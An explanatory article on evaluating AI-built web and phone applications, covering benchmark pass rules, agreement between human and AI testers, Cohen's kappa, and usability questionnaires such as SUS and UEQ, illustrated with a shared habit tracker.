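# How people judge applications built by AI

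## What is an AI-generated application, and why ask people to judge it?

An AI-generated application is a working program, usually a website or a phone app, that a code agent builds from a request written in ordinary language. A code agent is an AI system that writes, runs and revises code over many steps. These agents have improved quickly. In March 2026, *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models written specifications for web applications, and the best model's applications passed 61.8% of their tests on average. By December 3, 2026, the top score in the benchmark's public table (Vals AI, *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1*, 2026) was 83.52%, under a stricter rule for passing.

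Those scores count how many scripted tasks worked. They don't show whether anyone would want to use the application, and Tran and colleagues list visual design among the things they did not measure.

### From request to running program

Suppose someone asks an AI for a habit tracker to share with a flatmate. Both tick off their habits every day and can see how the other is doing. Tran and colleagues' collection includes a simpler app, for tracking only one's own habits, as an example of what a person might build for private use.

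In their set-up, the agent works in a sealed-off workspace with a terminal, a web browser and a database service. It has up to five hours and cannot ask the user anything. For the habit tracker, it would have to decide how the flatmates sign in, create database tables for people, habits and ticks, write the pages, connect them to the database, start the application and open it in the browser to check that it works. That last step seems to matter, because models that used the browser more while building tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72), although this does not prove that the checking caused the better scores. A generated application is the running program that one such run produces.

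Commercial app-building tools do most of this for a user who types a request. In *From Prompt to Product*, Ortiz, Hill and colleagues (2025) compared three of them, Replit, Bolt and Firebase Studio, by entering the same 96 requests into each and keeping the result of a single attempt. Bolt sometimes stopped to offer a choice between two options, and the researchers picked one at random, though a real user would probably have had a preference.

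### What tests, builds and screenshots miss

A unit test runs one small piece of code on a known input and checks the answer. For the habit tracker, a test might give the streak counter a tick for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday and check that it returns a streak of three. If the test passes, the arithmetic is right for at least that case, but the tick button on the page may still not be connected to the streak counter.

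A successful build shows that the code compiles into a program, but not that the program does its job, such as tracking habits in a habit tracker. *I-WebGenBench* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had models write interactive science demonstrations from 201 specifications, in one pass and with no chance to test their work. GPT-5.4's code built in 98 to 100% of cases, depending on the subject. An automated probe then clicked buttons, moved sliders and checked for any change on the page. By the paper's formula, an application counts as interactive if it responds even once, but GPT-5.4's rate was still only 48 to 66%.

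Newer agents, which can run and debug what they build, also leave controls that don't work. In *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 14 systems, including ones running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, page-by-page designs to turn into complete applications. In an audit of the web applications from 12 of the systems, 90.1% had at least one control that did not respond. The designs had about 325 marked controls per web application, so one dead control may be only a nuisance, unless it is an essential one, such as the tick button in the habit tracker.

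A screenshot shows what a page looked like at one moment. It can show that a button is in the right place and the right colour, but not whether the button works. On the web tasks, 13 of the 14 systems that Guo and colleagues tested scored better at placing controls than at making them work, so a screenshot will tend to make an application seem better than it is. Comparing screenshots automatically can fail even as a check on appearance. When three annotators rated how faithfully the pages matched the original designs, a common image-similarity score had almost no correlation with their ratings (0.04).

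Lost data is harder to spot than a dead button, because the application looks fine until the user comes back. *WebRISE* (2026) describes a test that types a draft into an editor, attaches an image, refreshes the page and opens the editor again. In the failing application, the draft was gone. *EvoWeb* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents extend an application over a series of requests. It traces many failures of the weakest model it examined, Claude Haiku 4.5, to pages that each kept their own copy of the data. In the shared habit tracker, this fault would keep one flatmate's ticks from reaching the other's screen. Crashes and failed builds made up 2.2% of Claude Fable 5's failures, compared with 13.7 to 17.3% for the other models. More of its failures were wrong values and styling. If that pattern holds, more of the faults left by better agents will be ones that a successful build does not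 reveal.

A browser agent, which is an AI system that operates an application by clicking and typing, can catch both the dead button and the lost data if its script includes the right step. It is less useful for detecting a confusing first screen. The flatmate might open the tracker, find two charts, an empty panel and a menu of icons, with no hint of where to add a habit, and close the tab. A browser agent whose script begins "add a habit called running" already has an instruction about what to look for, so it could find the right icon on its second try and the test would pass.

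People and automated checks can disagree about whether an application loaded. Ortiz and colleagues compared an automated check of their 288 applications with what participants reported, and the two matched for 88.2% of them. The gap was wide for Firebase Studio, where the check found that 84.4% of applications had loaded, but participants reported seeing one only 68.2% of the time. The researchers suspect that the check missed slow loading or display problems.

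### Effectiveness, efficiency, satisfaction and experience

Designers had terms for these differences long before code agents existed. The International Organization for Standardization sets them out in *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018), which defines usability by how well particular users can reach particular goals in particular circumstances, and divides "how well" into effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction.

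Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". For a generated application, this means how fully and correctly users can complete the tasks they requested it for, such as whether the flatmates can add habits, tick them off and see the right streaks. Efficiency is the "resources used in relation to the results achieved", where resources include time, effort and money. A tracker that needs six taps to record one glass of water is effective but inefficient. Satisfaction is the extent to which a user's physical, mental and emotional responses to using the application meet that user's needs and expectations. Because expectations count, a flatmate who hoped for little may be satisfied with an application that disappoints the other.

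User experience is broader. ISO defines it as a user's perceptions and responses resulting from "the use and/or anticipated use" of a product, whether they occur before, during or after use. It includes ease, appearance, trust, enjoyment and comfort, and researchers often measure it with questionnaires. According to the standard, it depends partly on brand image and on the user's earlier experiences, attitudes and skills. Two people can therefore have different experiences of the same habit tracker without either being mistaken.

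The standard also treats usability as an outcome of use, not an attribute of the product, which is the best reason for asking people. An engineer can read the tracker's code and find features that ought to help, but whether the flatmate manages to record a run on a phone at the bus stop also depends on the flatmate and the setting.

An application can do well on effectiveness and badly on experience, or the reverse. One version of the tracker might save every tick correctly but be a grey page of tiny text, which the flatmates find a chore and give up on within a week. Another might be a pleasure to use, with a small animation for each completed habit, but lose the whole record later in the week. A judge who spent three minutes with each would quite likely prefer the second. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) notes that applications that meet their functional requirements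 can still differ a good deal in usability or looks, and that the better-looking application may be the broken one.

An application can also be ineffective in two ways that need different repairs. If the flatmate cannot find the button for adding a habit, ISO calls that a "use error" rather than a "user error", to avoid blaming the user. If the flatmate finds the button and it does nothing, the application has malfunctioned. Recording only "task failed" leaves out whether the cause was a design problem or a bug.

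### Judges and verdicts

A judge is a person who evaluates a generated application. The judge may be the person who requested the application, a stranger from a survey panel or a professional tester. Ortiz and colleagues recruited judges through a survey platform, whereas the judges in the data that Chi and colleagues used had written the requests themselves.

An automated judge is an AI system that does the same job as a human judge. Many read the code or look at still images. Chi and colleagues studied what changes when the judge also has a record of an AI agent using the application.

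An absolute rating is a score, or a pass or fail, for one application on its own. In one task by Ortiz and colleagues, a participant added a 9 a.m. medicine to a reminder app, then rated how clear the app's purpose was and how easy the task had been, each from 1 to 5.

A paired comparison is a choice between two applications built from the same request. The same participants then saw two applications side by side and said which they found more trustworthy, more attractive and easier to use. Statistical models can turn many such choices into a ranking.

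Blinding means hiding from the judge which model or tool built the application. Tran and colleagues hid this from the people who checked their automated grading. Blinding guards against brand bias, since a judge who admires a company may otherwise be kinder to an application built with its model or tool.

### The application, the tool and the model

A person who judges an AI-generated application has used one application, but studies often report the results as if they were about a company's product or an AI model. The tool that made the application is a product such as Bolt or Replit. It contains a language model and software that engineers call a harness, which includes the model's standing instructions, the means of running code and browsing, and the rules for what the model sees as the work goes on. A study may want to measure any of these, but a judgment of the application does not directly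 measure the tool or the model.

One obstacle is that the same request produces different applications on different runs. Tran and colleagues had three models each build applications from six specifications, five times per specification. Separately, they graded a fixed set of applications five times. Depending on the model, between 73.5% and 92.5% of the variation in scores came from rebuilding, and the rest came from regrading. One good habit tracker may therefore be the result of a lucky run. Ortiz and colleagues, who kept one application per tool for each request, name this as a limitation. Their averages over 96 requests are still informative about the tools, but much less so about how a given tool would perform if run again on a given request.

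Judging the model from the tool's results is harder, because the harness also affects those results and researchers disagree about how much. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) kept the model and tasks fixed but changed how the harness shortened old material and responded to stalled work. The number of tasks solved completely rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and found that switching harnesses changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one.

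The two results conflict less than they seem to. Lewis's figures come from a test that kept the model's working memory very short, where managing that memory well should matter most. Liu and Han compared finished products and still found exceptions. One harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. Both studies used coding tasks rather than whole applications, so the size of the effect on an application like a habit tracker is uncertain, though it would be rash to assume it is zero.

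Benchmarks deal with this in different ways. Vals AI runs every model in the same harness, OpenHands, which makes the models easier to compare but shows only how they perform in that harness. Guo and colleagues list each model together with its harness and score the pair. Their ranking also changes with the kind of application. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex, came seventh on websites and first on Android apps. A study that asked only for websites would have been a poor guide to which system to use for a phone version of the habit tracker.

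### What a verdict depends on

Judging these applications is difficult mainly because a verdict depends on the application, the request and the person judging, and a score does not show how much each contributed. Ortiz and colleagues included a request for a digital pillbox that must remember its user's medicines and another for a pill reminder that must forget everything when the page reloads. Losing the data is a serious fault in the pillbox but a requirement for the reminder, so a judge who has not read the request cannot tell whether it is a fault. The judge's standard can also change. A person can become stricter without saying so, and an automated grader can be replaced by a stricter one. In November 2026, Vals AI regraded its existing applications with a new automated grader that passed a test only if every step succeeded, where 90% had been enough before. Scores fell across the board,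 although the applications had not changed.

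## How do people judge whether the application does what was asked?

A prompt is often a few sentences of ordinary language, too vague to test an application against directly. Evaluators therefore list the requirements in the prompt, write tasks that a user could complete only if the application met them, and divide each task into small steps that pass or fail. They have to make some choices that the prompt doesn't settle, so two careful evaluators can reach different verdicts on the same application.

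### From a prompt to a list of steps

Take the habit tracker for two flatmates. One requirement is that each flatmate can see the other's ticks. To test it, a judge could record a run as one flatmate and then look for it as the other:

1. Sign up as the first flatmate.
2. Add a habit called "running".
3. Tick it for today.
4. Check that the streak shows one day.
5. Sign out, then sign up as the second flatmate.
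6. Connect to the first flatmate's account.
7. Check that "running" appears with today's tick.

A person can follow these steps without seeing any code, and so can a browser agent.

Vibe Code Bench, from the evaluation company Vals AI, works this way on a larger scale. It has 100 specifications and 964 tasks, which Tran and colleagues call workflows. The workflows contain 10,131 substeps, or about ten each. GPT-5 drafted each specification together with 6 to 23 workflows. Two product managers then edited the drafts, decided whether to keep, change or drop each workflow, and checked line by line that the specification covered everything the workflow tested. An AI audit looked for remaining mismatches, which people then fixed.

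The ideas came from consumer apps, start-up proposals, consulting case studies and common business needs. No real user had requested these applications, so there was nobody to ask what an unclear sentence meant.

### What the prompt leaves open

Tran and colleagues allowed a test only if the specification mentioned the feature or a qualified engineer would see it as clearly following from the text. Engineers can disagree about what clearly follows. The one specification the paper prints in full, for a social network called Zeeter, limits posts to 280 characters. In one test, the tester tries to publish 281 letters and checks that the application blocks the post and shows a message about the limit. The specification does not mention a message. A text box that stopped accepting letters at 280 would respect the limit, but a strict tester could still fail it.

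The same specification calls for a "Trending" order without defining it. The test requires an older post with one like to rank above a newer post with none, although a designer could reasonably give new posts more weight.

The habit tracker prompt has similar gaps. It doesn't specify whether one missed day resets a streak, or whether one flatmate may delete the other's habits. The person who wrote the prompt would probably recognise a wrong choice at once, but a hired tester has to guess or go by the checklist.

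In November 2026, Vals AI corrected or deleted any step in its tests that no tester could carry out or that testers might interpret differently. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every coding leaderboard should also publish the hidden requirements that its tests assume. Readers could then tell a missing feature from a disagreement about what the prompt meant.

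Another way to make a request definite is to show people a finished example. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) did this with 100 students at ETH Zürich in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*. Vibe coding here means building software by describing it in words and trying out the result, without looking at the code. The students looked at sample applications, wrote prompts for an AI agent, tested what it built and asked for changes. A human grader then scored the final applications. Eight experts had agreed on the tasks through a structured process, and the tasks came with scoring criteria.

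This procedure differs slightly from Vibe Code Bench because the score depends on the student's description as well as the agent's work. If a student forgot to mention a button, the application would fall short of the sample even if the agent followed the prompt perfectly. This suited a study of students' skills. Scores rose with computer science achievement (a correlation of 0.39) and with writing skill (0.29). Equally strict grading for everyone would not change those correlations, but inconsistent grading would tend to weaken them.

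### Half-built features and blocked steps

A feature can be partly implemented. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that built the inner workings of a workflow-management application but left a placeholder where the pages should have been. A programmer might call that half finished, but a user had nothing to operate.

Shi and colleagues handle such cases by grading each criterion 0, 1 or 2. In a shopping application, an agent added the missing server functions after criticism, but the pages still sent some requests to the wrong places and the user's task broke off partway. The application's grade for running correctly stayed at 1. Under pass-or-fail grading, a judge would have to treat it like an application that works or like one that does nothing.

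Some failures also prevent a judge from reaching later steps. All ten Zeeter workflows begin with signing up for a new account. Tran and colleagues give each workflow a new browser session and its own account details so that one test cannot affect another. But a broken sign-up form causes all ten to fail, even if posting, searching and commenting would work once a user had signed up.

Many applications failed completely in the March 2026 results. All the applications built by the five best models started, but 12.8% scored zero. Of those built by the five worst models, 73.2% scored zero and 14.0% did not start. Across all models, missing features accounted for 46.7% of the failed workflows in applications that ran, and problems with signing in or permissions accounted for 20.4%.

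A score of zero is fair from the point of view of a user who cannot get into the application, but it is a poor measure of how much work remains, because the fix might take one line of code.

### How many steps must pass?

In the original Vibe Code Bench, a workflow passed if at least 90% of its steps succeeded, and an application's score was the percentage of its workflows that passed. Under the 90% threshold, a workflow with fewer than ten steps passed only if every step succeeded, while one with 10 to 19 steps could pass with one failed step.

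An application could pass a workflow even if it fails the important step. One Zeeter workflow checks that following a member changes the follower's feed and sends the member a notification. The last of its 11 steps is to confirm that the notification is there. An application that never sent the notification could still succeed on the other 10 steps, or 90.9%, and pass.

Tran and colleagues chose 90% so that small errors would not fail a nearly complete workflow, but Krishnan (2025) writes in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench* that Vals AI based the threshold on how often human testers agreed with each other. Suppose a tester wrongly fails 3% of the steps in a perfect application. About 26% of ten-step workflows would fail if every step had to pass, but under 4% would fail if one failure were allowed. However, a fixed allowance also lets workflows pass with real faults, such as a missing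 notification.

Vals AI ended that allowance in November 2026 by adopting a stricter rule. To limit false failures, a second AI model now reviews each failed check against screenshots and other records, and the failure counts only if they support it. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score under these rules, 83.52%.

That score can't be compared directly with March's leading score of 61.8% or with other results from before the change. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.5% in Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), published in October, but 78.49% in the December table. The listed cost per application also differed, $4.08 against $35.77, so these were separate builds and the stricter rule may not explain the whole drop.

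An even stricter standard requires the whole application to work. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a benchmark that the app-building company Replit uses to choose its models. Agents build 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests, and a build passes only if it passes all of its test plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Much of that gap arises because each product has many plans. The 544 plans average 32 per product, and if each plan had an independent 2% chance of failing, only about 52% of builds would have no failures.

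### Do people agree on the steps?

Vals AI does not use people for routine scoring. Krishnan considers human evaluation too slow and expensive for regularly measuring new models. But Tran and colleagues ran a human study to check their browser agents.

Three models each built an application from each of six specifications, which gave 18 applications and 1,401 steps to judge. Two reviewers from a pool of three tested each application. The reviewers practised on a sample question, then followed shared instructions to carry out every step by hand in a browser and mark it as a pass or a fail. They saw neither the code nor each other's marks, and did not know which model had built which application. Nobody settled their disagreements afterwards.

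The three pairs of reviewers agreed on 88.6%, 91.4% and 93.6% of the steps they had in common. Four AI models, each controlling a browser agent, also judged the applications. The table shows how often each model gave the same mark as each reviewer.

| Model controlling the browser agent | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 86.0% | 86.2% | 86.4% |
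| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.0% | 86.7% | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4% | 84.5% | 83.7% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.0% | 33.5% | 31.8% | 36.1% |

Across all pairs of evaluators, human or AI, agreement ranged from 31.8% between a person and GPT-5.2 to 93.6% between two people. Tossing a coin for each step would match a reviewer about half the time, so GPT-5.2's marks must have differed systematically from people's. Agreement for the other three agents was within a few percentage points of the agreement between people.

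If two reviewers agree on about 91% of steps and their disagreements fall at random, they would give identical marks on all ten steps of a workflow only about 39% of the time. The true figure is likely to be higher because disagreements probably cluster, since a reviewer who fails an early step may have to fail the ones after it.

The reviewers also had the steps in front of them. Their agreement shows that people can apply this checklist fairly consistently, at least on six of the benchmark's 100 specifications. The study did not test whether they would have written the same checklist from the same prompt.

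### Giving some criteria more weight

A missing requirement usually matters more than untidy code. Trace2Eval gives its criteria different weights to reflect such differences. Shi and colleagues selected 129 tasks from about 20,000 anonymised sessions between real users and coding agents from June and July 2026. Not all of the requests were for complete applications.

To decide what to grade, the researchers studied the reasons people gave for preferring one result to another. Experts reviewed these reasons and settled on 11 criteria in three groups. They gave accuracy 50% of the score, code quality 35% and user experience 15%. Implementing the requirements counts for 22.5% of the total score and running correctly for 20%.

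An application that does not start scores zero in Vibe Code Bench but can still earn points in Trace2Eval, where graders assess seven of the 11 criteria from the source code. Giving those points makes sense for a programmer who plans to repair the application, but the flatmates would have no use for an application that does not start.

The experts weighted each criterion by how much they thought it mattered to users, but the users who made the requests might have chosen different weights. For example, someone who wants a tracker for one month may not care about code quality.

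For the reference scores, two people graded each result independently and wrote down their reasons. A third person then looked at the grades, the reasons and the result, and decided the final score. Human graders agreed 92.9% of the time on whether a grade was zero or above zero. This measure treats a 1 and a 2 as the same, so it shows agreement on whether a result was usable at all, but not on whether it was partly or fully right. The researchers had refined the grade descriptions until people agreed well, and graders working from rougher descriptions would probably agree less.

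### Agreement beyond chance

Percentages like these can flatter the judges. If nearly every application works, two people who pass everything without looking will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

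A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Ortiz and colleagues calculated kappa for the audit of their 288 applications, in which both an automated check and the participants recorded whether each application appeared on screen.

| | Participants: appeared | Participants: did not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Check: passed | 197 | 16 |
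| Check: failed | 18 | 57 |

The check's results agreed with the participants' reports for 197 + 57 = 254 of the 288 applications, or 88.2%. The check passed 213 applications (74.0%), and participants reported that 215 had appeared (74.7%). If the two were independent, both would be positive for 0.740 × 0.747 = 55.2% of applications and both would be negative for 0.260 × 0.253 = 6.6%. Chance agreement is therefore 61.8%, and kappa is (0.882 − 0.618) / (1 − 0.618) = 0.69.

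This means agreement between the two was about 69% of the way from chance to perfect, which Ortiz and colleagues call "substantial". Their results for the separate tools imply that 215 applications passed the check, not 213, so the 16 and the 18 may be the wrong way round, though swapping them would not change kappa.

Kappa also depends on how common success is. Suppose two judges each pass 95% of applications and agree on 92% of them. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa would be only 0.16, even though the raw agreement is higher than in the audit. As code agents improve and failures become rarer, high raw agreement will be weaker evidence that judges are reliable.

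### When the check passes but people see nothing

In the audit, the automated check and the participants disagreed most about Firebase Studio. The check passed 84.4% of its applications, while participants reported seeing an application only 68.2% of the time.

The check first requested the page and looked for connection errors. If the server answered normally, the check then opened the page in an automated browser and looked for crashes and common page elements. A page with a menu bar above an empty space might pass, and so might a page that took so long to fill that a participant gave up.

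The participants also saw each application in a different setting, inside a frame on the survey page. Some web pages work when opened directly but not inside a frame. If that happened here, the survey partly caused the failure.

Careless answers are a less likely explanation. Ortiz and colleagues excluded participants who failed a trial with one working page and one broken page. Carelessness should also have affected the results for all three tools, but for Bolt the rate from the check (64.6%) was almost the same as the rate from participants (64.8%).

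Part of the gap may come from how the researchers counted. The 84.4% is 81 of 96 applications, but 68.2% does not correspond to a whole number of applications and seems to be an average of participants' reports. An application that appeared for seven people out of ten could count as a full success in the check but only as 0.7 in the average. Counting cannot explain the whole gap, because the two methods also gave opposite results for 18 individual Firebase applications.

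Averages can also hide disagreement. The check's results differed from the participants' judgments on nine of Bolt's applications, but the errors went in both directions and cancelled out, so Bolt's two rates were almost identical.

Ortiz and colleagues counted a side-by-side choice only if both applications had appeared, which left 1,071 of 1,986 comparisons. Firebase won most often in those comparisons, but they exclude every case in which its own application failed to appear.

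### Does a checklist measure effectiveness?

A critic could argue that all this measures only how well an application matches a checklist, whereas effectiveness, in ISO's sense, means whether users reach their goals. Unlike the flatmates, a tester has a list of steps, and so already knows that the habit tracker has a streak counter and that it should show one day after one tick.

Krishnan reports that browser agents were often more persistent than human testers at finding the right function, so an agent would correctly pass a step that a person had failed. The person was wrong about whether the feature exists, but their failure is evidence that some people can't use the application. Correcting the person's result removes that evidence.

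A higher checklist score can be ambiguous in the same way. Shi and colleagues turned their graders' criticisms into instructions and had agents use them to revise their work. Total scores rose by 10.05 percentage points on average, and by less when agents tried again without the criticisms. Some repairs were plainly useful, such as replacing the placeholder with real pages. But the agents revised their work to meet the same criteria used to grade it, so the size of the gain does not show how much better off users would be.

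Failing a well-chosen step is strong evidence that an application is ineffective, though passing it is weaker evidence that the application is effective. If nobody can add a habit to a habit tracker, the tracker does not work for anyone. Vibe Code Bench uses steps that a user would take through the visible interface, and it leaves the design of the pages to the agent building the application. A checklist like this can show that an application meets some of the conditions for being effective. It works less well when a step depends on an unstated requirement, because an application can fail that step and still suit the person who asked for it.

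Evaluators can get closer to measuring effectiveness by giving people a goal without the steps. Ortiz and colleagues partly did this when they left participants to work out how to add a medicine, but nobody then checked whether the application had saved it. For the habit tracker, an evaluator could ask two people to record a run and find out whether their flatmate had done the same, then check that both ticks were in the database. The list of steps would still help afterwards in working out where someone got stuck.

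## How do people judge what the application is like to use?

Suppose both flatmates record a run in the habit tracker and both ticks reach the database. One takes ten seconds, while the other takes three minutes, opens the settings page twice and nearly gives up. The tracker is effective for both, but their experiences of using it are different. Evaluators can detect these differences by watching people use the application or by asking them afterwards, and the two methods often produce different results.

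### Watching and asking

Observed measures are what an evaluator can record without asking for an opinion, such as how long a task took, how many mistakes a person made and whether they gave up. They are more useful for locating problems than for explaining them. If six people out of ten open the settings page while looking for the button that adds a habit, the button is probably in the wrong place. But if someone spends three minutes on one page, they may be lost, or they may be enjoying choosing a colour for each habit.

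Reported measures are people's own answers about ease, trust, appeal or enjoyment. They can cover things a log of clicks can't, such as whether the flatmate would trust the tracker with a habit they'd rather keep private. But people can be wrong about how well they did, which matters a lot for generated applications.

The application determines which kind deserves more weight. Brooke recalls in *SUS* (2013) that opinions hardly counted in his early work on displays for industrial plants, where a mistake could be dangerous. They counted for much more with office software, because a reputation for being difficult raised support costs and could put off buyers. A habit tracker is closer to office software, since the flatmates can stop using it whenever they like.

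### The System Usability Scale

Brooke wrote the System Usability Scale (SUS) in the 1980s at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Each visiting customer had about half an hour in the laboratory, so Brooke needed a questionnaire that a tired and possibly annoyed person would still complete. His original chapter, *SUS* (1995), lists the scale's ten statements, which respondents mark from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable ("I thought the system was easy to use"), and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable ("I found the system very cumbersome to use"). Brooke alternated them so that people would have to read each one.

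The score is:

SUS = 2.5 × [sum of (answer − 1) for the odd statements + sum of (5 − answer) for the even statements]

Suppose a flatmate answers 4 to every odd statement and 2 to every even one. Each odd statement contributes 4 − 1 = 3 points, and each even one contributes 5 − 2 = 3. The ten statements total 30 points, for a score of 30 × 2.5 = 75. Someone who answers 4 to every statement without reading them gets 15 points from the odd statements and 5 from the even ones, for a score of 20 × 2.5 = 50.

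Multiplying by 2.5 has no scientific purpose. Brooke wanted a scale from 0 to 100 because managers would grasp it quickly, but the score is easy to mistake for a percentage. A score of 75 does not mean that 75% of users were satisfied or that they completed 75% of their tasks. The average score is about 68. *SUStisfied?*, from UXPA, the professional association for user experience, equates a 70 with the 56th percentile and puts the top 15% of applications above 79. A 75 is therefore better than average but not outstanding, at least compared with the older software behind those figures.

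A low score also doesn't show what to fix. Brooke warns against interpreting the answers to single statements, but later researchers found that two statements, about needing technical help and having a lot to learn, form a separate measure of learnability. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports both parts for VibeTrace, a tool for following and correcting a code agent's work. After an eight-minute demonstration video, experienced users of such agents gave it 89.4 for usability but still only 71.9 for learnability. The combined score of about 86 doesn't show this difference.

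VibeTrace, though, is a tool for developers, not an application built by a code agent. Other recent SUS scores also concern the process of building rather than the result. *The Vibe Shift in Software Engineering* (2026) reports 71.4 for vibe coding, 74.6 for coding with GitHub Copilot and 65.8 for traditional coding. Someone could enjoy asking for a habit tracker and then hate using it. *VibeJam* (2026) describes a platform for studying how people build websites with agents. In its pilot, five students answered separate questions about the quality of their websites and about the experience of building them, including how easy the agent was to prompt and how much fun they had.

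Most of the scientific evidence for the scale came after its release. According to a review in the HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), the original chapter reported no test of reliability or validity. Later researchers tested the scale, and Brooke cites correlations of 0.79 and 0.95 with two longer questionnaires. That is good evidence that the questionnaires measure much the same opinion, but this opinion is only modestly related to performance.

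In one experiment, people's speed was barely related to how usable they rated the site. In *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability* (2019), 117 people used a mock website for a medical practice on four consecutive days. Each day they looked up a test result, found out how much a patient owed and booked an appointment. The correlation between their average time and their average SUS score was −0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. A day-by-day analysis found that faster people gave higher scores, but time accounted for only about 2% of the variation.

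### The User Experience Questionnaire

An evaluator can learn little from SUS about whether the tracker is dull. The User Experience Questionnaire (UEQ) covers more. It has 26 pairs of opposite terms, such as "boring" and "exciting". For each pair, people choose one of seven positions between the terms, scored from −3 for the most negative to +3 for the most positive. Half the pairs begin with the positive term, so evaluators reverse the answers to those pairs before averaging the answers within each of six scales.

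| Scale | What it covers | One of its pairs | Average in the 2017 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | Whether people like the product overall | annoying / enjoyable | 1.04 |
| Perspicuity | Whether it is easy to understand and learn | complicated / easy | 1.06 |
| Efficiency | Whether tasks take unnecessary effort | slow / fast | 0.97 |
| Dependability | Whether people feel in control | unpredictable / predictable | 1.07 |
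| Stimulation | Whether it is exciting and motivating | boring / exciting | 0.87 |
| Novelty | Whether it is creative and catches people's interest | conventional / inventive | 0.61 |

The averages come from *Construction of a Benchmark for the User Experience Questionnaire (UEQ)* (Schrepp, Hinderks and Thomaschewski, 2017), which covers 246 products, mostly business software and websites. Zero is a poor dividing line, because an attractiveness score of 0.6 is positive but would put a product in the bottom quarter. Averages above 2 are extremely unlikely, according to the *User Experience Questionnaire Handbook* (Schrepp, 2023), because people disagree and many avoid extreme answers.

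Separate scales can reveal a problem that a single total would hide. A tracker with a cheerful mascot might score 1.8 for stimulation but only 0.2 for dependability, because the flatmates never know whether a tick has registered. However, the scores depend on everyone reading the words the same way. In the dependability scale, "secure" is intended to mean that the user feels in control, but people rating a social network may think it refers to the safety of their data.

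Averages can also hide careless answers. In one of Schrepp's examples, someone rates a product as understandable (+2) and easy (+1), but also as difficult to learn (−3) and confusing (−2). The person probably didn't notice that the positive terms had switched sides, but the average of −0.5 looks like a lukewarm opinion. Schrepp suggests treating a response as suspicious if, on two or three of the scales, the answers within the scale differ by more than three points.

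### AgileGen: an early use on generated software

In *Empowering Agile-Based Generative Software Development through Human-AI Teamwork*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2024) used the UEQ to evaluate applications built by their own system, AgileGen. AgileGen expands a short request into scenarios that describe what the application should do in particular situations. Users can normally edit these scenarios before AgileGen writes the code, but the researchers turned editing off when comparing it with other systems, so that every system worked without human help.

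Twenty people took part and received $20 each. Eleven were students, and the rest worked in fields such as finance, education and design. Eight had only basic computer skills, and two had programmed for more than three years. After a training session with two practice applications, each person judged three projects with the systems' names hidden.

Of the 60 projects, 30 came from a public collection of small web projects, ten were the participants' own requests, and 20 came from a set of software tasks called SRDD. On the first 40, the study compared AgileGen with the agents AutoGPT and GPT-Engineer, two versions of the agent system ChatDev, and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) prompted to think step by step. On the SRDD projects, it compared AgileGen only with ChatDev, running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

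The judges first rated "executability" from 0, for an application that did not work or was nothing like the request, to 3, for one that worked flawlessly and matched the request exactly. On the 40 web projects, 50% of AgileGen's applications scored 3 and 45% scored 2. Only 2.5% of the newer ChatDev's applications scored 3 and 65% scored 2, while 97.5% of AutoGPT's scored 0 or 1. On the SRDD projects, 15% of AgileGen's applications scored 3 and the rest scored 2. None of ChatDev's scored 3, and half of those it built with GPT-4 scored 0.

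AgileGen's average UEQ score on the web projects was 1.26. Attractiveness and dependability scored highest, and only novelty scored below 1. On five of the six scales, a score of 1.26 would count as "above average" in the 2017 benchmark. In the comments, one person who had asked for a tool to pick students at random in class was pleased to find a list for excluding absent ones, which the request had not mentioned. Another tried a shooting-practice application that had scored 2 for executability and said it felt more like a training log than a game.

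AgileGen probably did produce more working applications than these rivals, because a gap in executability of half of 40 projects against one in 40 is unlikely to be chance. The exact figures are less certain. With 45% of projects scoring 2 and 50% scoring 3, the average must be at least 2.4, but another table in the paper gives 2.25, so one of the figures must be wrong or come from a different version.

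The UEQ result is weaker evidence. Only one person judged each project, so a low score could mean a mediocre application or a harsh judge. The reported scores cover only AgileGen and stripped-down versions of it, not its rivals. The judges had also just seen many broken applications, which may have made a working one seem better. Their workload was heavy too, since each web project came in 13 forms, counting the stripped-down versions. A judge with three web projects who completed every questionnaire would have rated over a thousand pairs of words. All the systems are long out of date, so the study is now more useful as an example of method than as a guide to what code agents can build.

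### Does a good-looking application seem easier to use?

Zhang and colleagues also tested AgileGen without the step that plans how the pages look. The average score for executability, which is supposed to measure function, fell from 2.25 to 1.80. Part of that drop came from applications working less well, since the share of automated tests passed also fell, from 62.5% to 54.0%. But the judges may also have given lower executability scores because the pages looked plain.

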